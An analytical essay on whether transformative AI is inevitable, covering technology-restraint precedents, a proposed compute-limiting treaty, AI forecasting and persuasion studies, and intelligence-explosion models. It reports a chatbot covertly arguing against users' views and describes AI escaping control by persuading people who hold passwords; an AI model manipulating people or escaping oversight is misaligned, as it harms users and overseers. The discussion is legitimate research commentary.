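*The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) argues unusually directly that transformative AI is inevitable. It compares humanity to a stream that reaches the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. The three write for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and the essay ends by inviting readers to apply for a job there.

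Their first body of evidence is simultaneous invention. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult, working independently on different continents, discovered the same process for making aluminum in 1886. In 1876, Alexander Graham Bell's lawyer filed for a patent on the telephone on the same day that Elisha Gray filed notice of an almost identical design. Isolated civilizations also converged, as when the Aztecs developed irrigation, currency and professional armies without contact with Spain. Barnett and colleagues infer that nature largely fixes the order in which people discover technologies, and that an invention soon follows once its prerequisites exist.

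This is strong evidence that one inventor's refusal seldom matters, but much weaker evidence about whether governments could prevent a technology, because nobody was trying to prevent aluminum or the telephone.

The second body of evidence concerns attempts to control technology. Britain banned the export of industrial machinery in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, but the policy collapsed within five years as the software spread online. Barnett and colleagues accept that countries have restrained nuclear power and human cloning, but they think both cases were easy, because other fuels can replace nuclear power and cloning would take decades or longer to give anyone a competitive advantage. They conclude that restraint fails when a technology offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military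 advantages".

*Jan Kulveit's Shortform* objects that the argument treats humanity's ability to coordinate as fixed, although it could improve. Whether it could improve enough to restrain AI development depends on what made restraint possible in the past.

### Technologies that people restrained or abandoned

| Technology | What happened | What helped or hindered restraint | Does this apply to AI? |
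|---|---|---|---|
| Human cloning | No confirmed birth | Nobody would gain much soon | No, AI already brings large gains |
| Germline editing (heritable changes to human embryos) | At least one scientist broke the ban | Little immediate gain, strong moral opposition | The opposition might, the small gain does not |
| Supersonic passenger flight | Airlines gave it up in 2003 | High costs, noise, and slower aircraft that did the same job | Only if AI fails to repay its costs |
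| Nuclear weapons | Nine states have them | Scarce material and large plants that inspectors can find | Partly, through specialized chips |
| Strong encryption | US controls collapsed | Anyone could copy the software | Yes for finished models, less so for training new ones |

Supersonic flight is the weakest precedent for a deliberate halt. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, and many countries banned airliners from flying at supersonic speed over land because of the noise. But Concorde also burned a lot of fuel and carried few people. If it had been cheap to run, airlines would have had a strong reason to fight the bans. The case shows that people don't always use what they can build, but it is weak evidence that a profitable technology can be stopped.

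The restraint on germline editing is a closer precedent for a halt on AI, because scientists gave up something they could do. In 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him, a Chinese court sent him to prison, and the practice did not become routine. This restraint counts as a success despite his violation, because the harm stayed small. If MIRI is right about superintelligence, a single violation could kill everyone, so a ban on AI would have to work far better.

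Nuclear weapons raise the same difficulty. Barnett and colleagues cite them as proof that restraint fails, since several countries built them despite efforts to limit their spread. Yet many more countries could have built them and did not. South Africa dismantled the bombs it had, and the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the 1980s to about 12,000. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, cites the historian Roland, who writes that an invention opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. For MIRI, however, the danger begins when somebody builds a superintelligence, so a halt would have failed if nine states had one, the number that now have nuclear weapons.

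The possibility of inspection carries over best from the nuclear case. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips that few companies can make. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues relies on this dependence. It would ban training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations in total, and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24, so the limit is below what some existing models required. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a leading AI chip of recent years, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

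Chips are harder to monitor than enriched uranium because they have many legitimate uses, and a chip that runs an existing model looks the same as one that trains a new one. Inspectors would therefore need continuing access. Better algorithms also let developers do more with the same number of operations, so the treaty bans some research too. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers to detect that research. The research ban seems to be the treaty's weakest part, because a few people can work on an algorithm without a large, visible plant.

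The other problem is getting countries to participate. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, China's nearest company would catch up in about six months, and that if both stopped but other countries continued, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. They believe their treaty would have been technically sufficient in November 2025, but concede that the political will did not exist and that further progress in AI could make the treaty less effective.

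Barnett and colleagues accept that governments may be able to delay a technology, and deny only that humanity can give it up for good. MIRI's proposed treaty would delay superintelligence until people can build it safely, which Scher and colleagues say could take decades. So the practical disagreement is about how long a delay could last. The arguments about aluminum and the Aztecs don't help answer that, but the encryption case suggests a short delay for anything that spreads as software, and the nuclear case suggests a longer one while the hardware remains scarce.

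### Ideology and interest

Some critics think that the belief in AGI's arrival rests more on its believers' values than on evidence. Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres coined the acronym TESCREAL for seven overlapping movements that they consider influential in Silicon Valley: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The first four look forward to a future beyond present human limits, and the others are, roughly, about reasoning well, doing as much good as possible and protecting the distant future. Gebru and Torres ask how AGI became a dominant goal in AI in a 2024 paper, introduced in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*. They trace the values behind that goal to the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the 20th century.

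O'Sullivan focuses more on who benefits from these claims than on where they came from. He notes that executives such as Sam Altman of OpenAI warn of catastrophe while racing to build the technology. He thinks the warnings help them, because a company that claims to be building humanity's last invention can justify an enormous valuation and present itself as indispensable. He also suggests that a forecast of AGI in five to 20 years is convenient because it is near enough to attract investment but far enough away to delay accountability. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* likewise traces how OpenAI and others revived the term "AGI" in the 2010s and used it in their marketing.

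The usual reply is that where a belief came from, or whom it benefits, does not make it false. A drug may work even though its maker profits when doctors believe in it, but the profit is a reason to look for a trial that the company did not run. Likewise, an executive's prediction of AGI deserves little weight as testimony, but the executive's interest does not discredit a mathematical proof that anyone can check.

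Financial interest also explains some believers better than others. The theory that people hold this belief because it helps raise money does not easily explain MIRI, which also expects superintelligence but wants to forbid the work that gives AI companies much of their value. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed treaty would impose costs on industry and financial markets.

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts part of the ideology critique, agreeing that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that outsiders might miss, including that human minds are not unique and that the future will soon become very strange. But Brennan objects that Torres treats loosely related beliefs as a single creed, when many effective altruists, for example, worry about AI without accepting transhumanism. Brennan sees the real dispute as factual, because whether someone worries more about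 AI than about climate change depends on whether they think AI might cause extinction within 30 years. Brennan adds that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research and so wants much the same thing as Yudkowsky.

Two of the critics' arguments do not depend on anyone's motives. O'Sullivan observes that researchers have promised human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since the middle of the 20th century. That record is good reason to distrust any particular date, though it cannot show that today's systems will stall where earlier ones did. The other argument, which Gebru and Torres make in the abstract reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, is that engineers can test a system for safety if it is built for a specific use, but cannot properly test one whose uses nobody has defined. If they are right, this is a reason not to build AGI even if it is feasible, and MIRI could accept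 that reason.

### How the belief can produce a race

A false belief can become true because people act on it. The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy, and Jedlička cites Merton's example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Fisher and Severini think AGI could follow the same pattern. They argue that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

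A little arithmetic shows how the belief can change a decision. Suppose a company thinks that superintelligence would cause a catastrophe with probability *p*, whoever builds it, and that if the company holds back, somebody else will build it with probability *q*. Building brings the company a gain of *b*, and a catastrophe would cost it *L*. Building is then worth *b* − *pL*, and holding back is worth −*qpL*. The company does better by building whenever

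*b* > (1 − *q*)*pL*.

Suppose the catastrophe has a probability of 10 percent and would cause a loss of 1,000, and the gain is 5. If the company thinks there is a 90 percent chance that others will go ahead, the right-hand side is 10 and it should hold back. At 99 percent, the right-hand side falls to 1 and the company should build, even though it considers the catastrophe just as likely and as harmful as before. If it is certain that others will go ahead, any gain is enough. Once it starts building, its rivals have a reason to raise their own estimates of *q*.

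Real companies seem to reason this way. According to Scher and colleagues, Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because he believed it would happen without him. A company that considers itself more careful than its rivals has a further reason to build, a view O'Sullivan attributes to Altman. Governments can reason the same way about each other. O'Sullivan argues that talk of an arms race between the United States and China makes restraint look unpatriotic and discourages the cooperation that might end the race. An agreement with inspections would counter this reasoning by giving each side evidence that the other had stopped.

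The comparison with the bank is limited because customers can ruin a bank just by withdrawing their money, whereas belief in AGI only attracts money and talent, and the machines still have to work. A race can make the second claim true, and perhaps the third, but only if the first is true. Expectation can also work against the race. Jedlička argues that people who see a disruptive technology coming may organize to resist it, and that many forecasts of catastrophe leave this out.

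A race can continue even after people no longer hold the belief that started it. The United States began its atomic bomb project largely out of fear that Germany would build one first. Late in 1944, the physicist Joseph Rotblat learned that the Germans had abandoned their attempt, and left the project. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

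## How far can machine intelligence exceed ours?

A race to build superintelligence can succeed only if superintelligence is possible. People who expect it rely on four claims, and it is easy to accept one and doubt the next:

1. Machines can think, at least in the sense of solving problems that people have to think about.
2. No task has a ceiling at the level of the best human performance.
3. Intelligence is one general ability and not a collection of separate ones, so a machine that outdoes us at some tasks can come to outdo us at nearly all of them.
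4. Greater intelligence brings greater power over the world.

The doom-oriented and accelerationist positions both need all four. If any one were false, each argument would lose a step.

| If this were false | Problem for the doom-oriented argument | Problem for the accelerationist argument |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can think | No AI could plan a takeover | No AI could tutor a child or design a drug |
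| No ceiling at human level | AI could be no more cunning than the people guarding it | AI would find nothing that good scientists would miss |
| One general ability | An AI could excel at mathematics and still be unable to deceive anyone | Success in mathematics would not carry over to medicine |
| Intelligence brings power | A brilliant AI would still lack the means to overcome humanity | Brilliant ideas would still wait years for trials and factories |

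Both positions can rely on weaker versions of their claims. Some tasks have a performance ceiling, since nobody can beat a careful child at tic-tac-toe, but the arguments require only room for improvement in tasks that matter, such as scientific research.

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) listed five assumptions behind the fear of superhuman AI and argued that no evidence supported any of them. One, that AI is already improving exponentially, is about speed. The other four correspond closely to the claims above.

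On the first claim, Kelly doubts that engineers can reproduce human thought in silicon. In theory any general-purpose computer can run any computation, but only with unlimited memory and time, so he thinks a real machine made of different material will think differently. Mitchell (2021) raises a related doubt in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, arguing that AI researchers wrongly assume that intelligence happens only in the brain, when work in neuroscience and psychology suggests that even abstract concepts depend on the body.

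These are good arguments against copying a human mind, but they don't show that a different kind of mind would perform worse. Kelly's own comparison with flight suggests the opposite, because inventors achieved flight by putting propellers on a fixed wing, a method no animal uses. Williams, who doubts that superintelligence is imminent, thinks responsible skeptics should not assume that human abilities depend on something machines could never replicate.

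### Is there a ceiling at human performance?

MIRI argues that we have no reason to expect AI to stop at the human level, and its main example is the board game Go. Within a year, Go programs went from never having won a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. A later program, AlphaGo Zero, surpassed every human player after three days of training, without studying any human games.

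MIRI also gives physical reasons to expect machines to exceed human intelligence in other areas. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Engineers can give an AI more computing power by connecting more chips, but evolution could not keep enlarging the human brain without widening the birth canal and making it harder to walk upright.

Kelly objects that nothing physical is infinite, and he asks how anyone knows that humans are not already at the limit of intelligence. His objection does little to weaken MIRI's argument, because a finite limit can still be far above human ability. The speed of light is finite, yet it is about 30 million times as fast as a sprinter. But his question is fair, and the evidence from Go can't settle it for other tasks.

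Narayanan and Kapoor think games give misleading intuitions about AI. Chess rewards high-speed calculation, which most work does not require. A program can also practice a game against itself without risk, which is how AlphaZero learned chess in hours. Self-driving cars also improved through practice, but this took more than two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous.

Open problems in mathematics are a better test than Go, because generations of experts have already tried to solve them. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, puts a tight bound on how irregularly the prime numbers are distributed. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and announced the result on 20 November 2026. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he steered the work, starting in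 an easier setting and then moving to one where he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made an essential suggestion near the end.

Alpöge published the proof as about 17 million lines of code, without an accompanying paper. The code is in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A computer can also verify a valid proof of the wrong statement, so people still had to confirm that the code expressed Riemann's conjecture. The Lean community and the community around Mathlib, Lean's library of established mathematics, did so within a day. *Mathematicians Certify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reports that they declared both the statement and the proof correct.

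The hypothesis is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Williams notes that AI had already solved another earlier in the year.

In mathematics, the answer to Kelly's question is that people working alone had not reached the limit. We still don't know how far above us the limit lies, and the Riemann proof was joint work, so it doesn't show what Claude could have done unaided. Mathematics, like Go, is also easy to practise, because a computer can check the answer and a failed attempt hurts nobody. If AI were going to pass the human level only in some fields, mathematics would be an obvious candidate.

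### One ability or many?

Kelly objects that minds cannot be ranked on a single scale. Nobody can put a parrot, a dolphin and an octopus in order of intelligence, and a squirrel can remember the locations of several thousand acorns for years. He concludes that the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. He also argues that every design involves trade-offs, so a machine built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialized one.

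The first conclusion goes too far. If a machine beat people at every task they cared about, it would hardly matter whether human and machine intelligence could be measured on one scale. Trade-offs are a better reason to doubt that such a machine could exist. A reply to Kelly, *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, argues that the trade-offs that limit human brains come from their biology and need not limit machines.

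Forecasting provides some evidence about how much specialization helps. Companies build forecasting systems by taking a general model such as ChatGPT or Claude and adding software that guides it through a long research process. Scott Alexander's blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) cites an estimate by Metaculus, a forecasting contest website, that this software improves forecasts about as much as nine months of progress in the underlying models. Some people in the field think the figure is higher. Kelly was right that specialization helps, but in forecasting the general models seem to catch up with a specialist within a year or so.

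Mitchell warns against assuming that success at a narrow task is a step toward general intelligence. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, who compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon. She adds that people misjudge which tasks are hard for machines. Seeing and moving, which feel effortless to us because evolution has refined them for so long, are among the hardest, while mathematics and chess have proved relatively easy.

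Mitchell counted mathematics among the things machines do well, so the Riemann proof does not refute her. But her contrast between narrow and general systems fits 2026 less well than it fitted 2021. Her example of a supposed first step toward general AI was Deep Blue, a chess computer. Claude is a general model that has helped with the Riemann hypothesis and outperformed professional fundraisers in an experiment.

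Her point about easy tasks has held up much better. In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Google researchers tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. Their average fell to 86 percent when the researchers required a model to be right every time, across repeated attempts and slightly altered versions of a question. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found that models had consistent weaknesses on a set of 2,876 visual questions that people answer easily.

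The Google researchers built their exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so its results overstate how often models fail in ordinary use. The exam still shows that a model can be superhuman in one area and unreliable in another. Such unreliability matters for any long plan. If each of 50 steps has a 98 percent chance of success and nobody can correct a mistake, the plan succeeds only 36 percent of the time. An AI that notices and repairs its errors would succeed much more often.

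Uneven performance is consistent with MIRI's view, which expects weak AIs to show "a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills" and only strong ones to exceed us in all areas. The exam results would count against this view if later models kept failing the same easy questions while their best work continued to improve.

### From intelligence to power

Kelly calls the fourth claim "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. He argues that no mind could work out how cells age just by reading the existing literature, because the necessary data do not exist yet. Somebody has to run the experiments, which can go no faster than the cells grow. Because this is an argument about delay, it counts against expecting a cure for cancer within weeks of superintelligence, but much less against expecting one within 20 years.

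Narayanan and Kapoor object to the word "intelligence." They think the property that matters is power, which they define as the ability to modify one's environment. People today differ little biologically from their distant ancestors, but they can alter the planet's climate because they have better knowledge and tools. Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as another such tool, so they think it should be compared with people who use AI. They see no useful sense in which AI would be more intelligent than those people.

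Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI's capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. They disagree with MIRI about whether people can stop a highly capable system from acquiring dangerous power. MIRI thinks trying to stop it is hopeless and that safety depends on giving the system the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the system's power, for instance by giving it access only to what a task requires.

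The distinction is useful, since a system that can prove theorems has no power over a bank account until someone connects it to one. But comparing AI with people who use AI proves less than it seems to. A person who does whatever the AI recommends will perform as well as the AI, however capable it becomes, while contributing nothing. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that this has already happened in chess, where a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the program. To stay in control, people have to be able to tell when the AI is wrong, and that depends on how far its abilities exceed theirs.

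### A prediction about human limits

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that in many areas people already perform about as well as anyone could, because the remaining errors are due to chance. They predicted that AI will not be able to "meaningfully outperform trained humans" in two such areas. One is forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if the humans work in teams and have simple automated tools. The other is "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

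Narayanan and Kapoor's wording leaves some room for argument, since they set no deadline and admitted it was unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses, such as limited patience in persuasion. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critic says both predictions are already false or soon will be. Alexander, who generally disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor, says he has found no decisive refutation of them on this point and calls it a great test case.

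#### Forecasting

The argument from chance is easiest to see in the Brier score, a common measure of forecasts. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If the true chance is *p* and a forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

The first term is the irreducible error, which equals 0.21 if a candidate has a 70 percent chance of winning. A forecaster who says 80 percent can expect a score of 0.22, so even a superintelligence that knew the exact chance would do only 0.01 better.

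However, the "true chance" depends on what a forecaster can find out. Someone who had read enough to know that the candidate's chance was really 95 percent could expect a score of about 0.05. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026), a human forecaster describes research as AI's main advantage. A language model can do in half an hour what would take him a week, and for one question an AI system read official election results in Amharic. Whether people are close to the limit therefore depends on how much useful information they leave unread.

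AI systems caught up with the best human forecasters during 2026.

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Metaculus Cup, spring 2026 | People came first and second, an AI third |
| ForecastBench, July 2026 | AI statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters |
| Metaculus Cup, summer 2026 | AIs came first and second |
| Ten professionals against the ten best bots, May to August 2026 | Professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie |

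De Neufville reports the ForecastBench result, which comes from the Forecasting Research Institute. AFP reported the summer cup, which no AI had won before, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). The last comparison is from Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

The cups are the weakest evidence here. Each has only about 50 questions, so luck matters a lot. The AI that came third in spring was about 40th partway through the summer contest. Even de Neufville, who works with Preseen, the company that built that AI, likens the cups to exhibition matches.

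Wilson's comparison matches the wording of the prediction most closely because it compares AI with a team of professionals. The result was a tie, which is not meaningful outperformance, so the prediction has held so far. But the professionals led by 20 points in spring 2025, and we would also see a tie if AI were on its way past them. The gap was already about this small in spring 2026, which might be the first sign of a plateau, though two readings are too few to tell. Alexander expects the answer to be fairly clear by mid-2027 and decisive a year later.

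#### Persuasion

AI has moved ahead of humans in persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner et al., 2026) reports four experiments with almost 7,000 participants, who did not know whether their partner was a person or a machine. AI shifted people's views on British policy questions by about 14 points on a 100-point scale, about 6 points more than world championship debaters did. The debaters had researched the issues in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. Even after they had practiced against the AI and reviewed what it would have said, they shifted views by about 4 points less than it did.

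The AI normally replied in under a second with nearly 300 words. The coached debaters matched its persuasiveness only when the researchers limited its replies to about 55 words and delayed them by a minute and a half. Under these limits, the number of factual claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. For both people and machines, making more claims was associated with being more persuasive. Accuracy seemed to matter little, and participants mostly could not tell which claims were false.

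In the last experiment, Claude competed against 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. The average donation was 21 pence higher after a conversation with Claude than after one on a neutral topic, and 7 pence higher after a conversation with a canvasser.

This comes close to the prediction without contradicting it. Giving away money has a cost, but Narayanan and Kapoor had already said that an experiment in which people could give up a £20 bonus to charity showed little, because people often donate willingly. So they didn't change their terms afterward. But those terms make the prediction hard to test, since no ethics committee would let researchers try to persuade people to seriously harm themselves. The nearest substitute might be to compare the losses from scams run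 by AI with those from scams run by people.

The evidence counts more against the reasoning behind the prediction than against its wording. Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people are already near the limit in persuasion and that speed is irrelevant in most areas. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI could persuade better than skilled humans, and they traced most of its advantage to how fast and how much it wrote. The effects faded, however. When the researchers contacted participants again, in most cases about ten months later, a shift of 13 points had shrunk to 2, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

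Being persuasive is also different from having influence. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For some, the chatbot covertly argued against their opinion on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. After eight weeks, this had moved support for a specific proposal by an estimated 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from zero, though the effect on a broader scale of attitudes was just large enough to detect. In a separate group, one openly persuasive conversation moved support by 21 points.

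One obstacle was that the chatbot had few opportunities to make its arguments. It raised the subject in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and four in ten users never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to steer people toward economic topics. Users who heard the arguments more often were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. Users of this chatbot also rated it as more biased than users of the ordinary chatbot rated theirs, and they were less willing to keep using it.

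The experiment did not compare AI with people, so it cannot show whether human persuaders are near the limit of how persuasive anyone can be. It is relevant to the fourth claim because it measured how much influence a persuasive system gains in ordinary use, which was very little. However, the researchers had deliberately restrained the chatbot, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of only changing its instructions. Mass opinion may also be the wrong thing to measure. An AI trying to escape human control would not need to win over millions of voters if it could persuade a few people with the right passwords, and it could talk to them for as long as they were willing to listen.

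## Will AI progress speed itself up and transform the economy?

People often merge two premises about the speed of change. The first is that AI will do the research that improves AI, so that progress accelerates into an intelligence explosion. The second is that the economy will change as fast as the technology does. Either could be true without the other. A company's models might improve a thousandfold in a year while hospitals and building sites changed little, or AI might improve at a steady pace and still transform the economy within a few decades.

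The argument for AI doom relies mostly on the premise that AI progress will speed itself up, since a superintelligence could be dangerous before it had changed any industry. Andreessen's argument needs the premise that AI will transform the economy, because the AI tutors and cures he predicts won't help anyone until people use them.

### A simple model of an intelligence explosion

Imagine that AI has taken over all research on AI software and works with a fixed stock of chips. Let *S* be the quality of the software, for example how much useful work it gets out of each chip, and let *R* be all the research done so far. The simplest model makes two assumptions:

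- *S* grows in proportion to *R* raised to the power *r*. Each time cumulative research doubles, software quality doubles *r* times.
- Better software does research faster, so the pace of new research is proportional to *S*.

For *S* to double, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much new research as the one before. But the improved software does that research twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

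2^(1/*r*) ÷ 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long as the last. If *r* is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster. If it is below 1, they slow down, even though AI is doing all the work and getting better at it.

| *r* | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings (a thousandfold improvement), as a multiple of the first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 183 percent longer | About 17,900 |
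| 0.8 | 19 percent longer | 25 |
| 1 | The same | 10 |
| 1.2 | 11 percent shorter | 6.3 |
| 3.6 | 39 percent shorter | 2.5 |

If *r* stayed at 1.2, infinitely many doublings would take only about 9.2 times as long as the first. If the first took six months, software quality would become infinite in less than five years. That can't happen in reality, so *r* would have to fall as the software approached its physical limits. The model describes how an explosion could start but doesn't specify how far it would go.

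### Is *r* above 1?

Nobody has measured *r* for AI that does research on itself, so people estimate it from other evidence. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with 1.2 in the middle. Those are the top and bottom rows of the table, so the range is compatible with almost any outcome.

Past research in other fields gives very different values of *r*. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models the productivity of the whole US economy with figures from earlier work by Bloom and colleagues, which imply an *r* of only about one-third. If *r* were that low for AI software, automated research would slow down quickly.

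The philosopher David Thorstad makes the fullest case for skepticism in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). He argues that good ideas get harder to find, that a few slow steps can delay a whole process, that physical limits stop any exponential trend, and that large improvements in hardware or software may bring only small gains in intelligence.

His first point is true, but it doesn't settle the matter. Computer chips are the usual example. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips took more than 18 times as many researchers by the 2010s as in the early 1970s. Yet density doubled about 20 times over that period, while research effort doubled only about four times, which implies an *r* of roughly 5. Ideas got much harder to find and still arrived fast enough that, in this model, a chip that designed chips would have sped itself up. (A real one would have had to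 wait for somebody to build the factories.)

Thorstad's point about intelligence is more damaging because it challenges the model's second assumption. Software that is twice as efficient may not be twice as good at research. If research ability rose by only a fixed amount with each doubling of *S*, the doublings would eventually slow down whatever the value of *r*. The best reply is that a company could run twice as many copies of the more efficient software on the same chips, doubling the work done even if no copy is cleverer. This only partly answers the objection, because a project with twice as many workers seldom finishes in half the time.

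### Computing power and experiments

Researchers also need chips to test their ideas. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, uses a simple formula in which labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, so research speed depends on the square root of each. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) applies this formula to today's companies, but it can also be applied to the model above. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the quality of the software raises research speed by only about 41 percent. Each doubling then takes less time than the last only if *r* is above 2. With *r* at 1.2, the value measured for labor and chips growing together, each doubling would take 26 percent longer than the last.

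Better algorithms can partly offset a fixed supply of chips, because they let the same chips run more experiments. But some algorithms may be better only in very large training runs, so small experiments would not identify them.

### Time horizons

METR defines a model's *time horizon* as how long skilled people need for tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, which may be minutes.

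Time horizons in METR's original measurements doubled every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). On 20 November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities AI needs for AI research are still improving quickly and getting harder to measure. They added open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, and found that some abilities continued to improve exponentially.

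The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. METR treats the average human time for a task as exact, although it sometimes comes from a few attempts or, where nobody succeeded, from an estimate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for this and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times contain a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people. The trend could also be affected if METR's most skilled testers did the hardest tasks, because those tasks would then look shorter than they are, and only METR has the data to check this.

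Research also takes judgment, which is harder to test. Newsroom America describes two attempts by METR to test it. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Models are weaker at judgment than at coding because companies improve them largely through reinforcement learning, which works best where a computer can check the results. In this method, a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever succeeds. The research institute Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities appears mainly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. If people still have to choose which research to pursue, their judgment could become the slow step in an otherwise automated process.

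### Has the feedback begun?

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence about the first premise. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score.

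Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. METR describes the recent pace as "around twice" the historical rate, but would not be surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3.

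Something other than AI might have caused the faster pace of AI progress, so the pace alone does not show that AI is speeding up its own development. METR is confident that growth in computing power for training does not explain the change, and it tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the reasons for crediting AI, on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR took no payment from Anthropic, and this independence makes its judgment considerably more credible, but outsiders must still largely trust the claim that AI caused the acceleration.

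In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments begun in 2024, the pseudonymous writer proposes a more mundane explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Nobody thought AI was doing the research then. The improvement of Anthropic's models sped up by a similar amount in late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

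METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. If a new training method caused the acceleration, progress should have jumped once to a faster but steady rate, whereas feedback should make the rate keep rising. nostalgebraist sees a single jump in the public models, followed by a roughly straight line. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, replies that this account doesn't hold once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. There are only a few of these models, and another year of data should make the answer much clearer.

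Another difficulty is that "twice as fast" assumes a scale on which every point represents the same amount of improvement. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI has no such scale. One degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature anywhere on the scale, but a ten-point gain on a benchmark may be trivial at one level and enormous at another. This objection applies to METR's figure, though it is weaker when several different measures show the same trend.

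### How much faster the researchers must be working

If METR is right about the cause, AI must be speeding up the researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra sets out the steps:

1. A model's capability depends on training computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its software. If only software progress has sped up, it must be running about two to three times as fast to double progress overall.
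2. Software progress depends on labor and experiments equally, on Cotra's assumption. Labor must therefore rise by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's rough guess for the boost needed today is tenfold.

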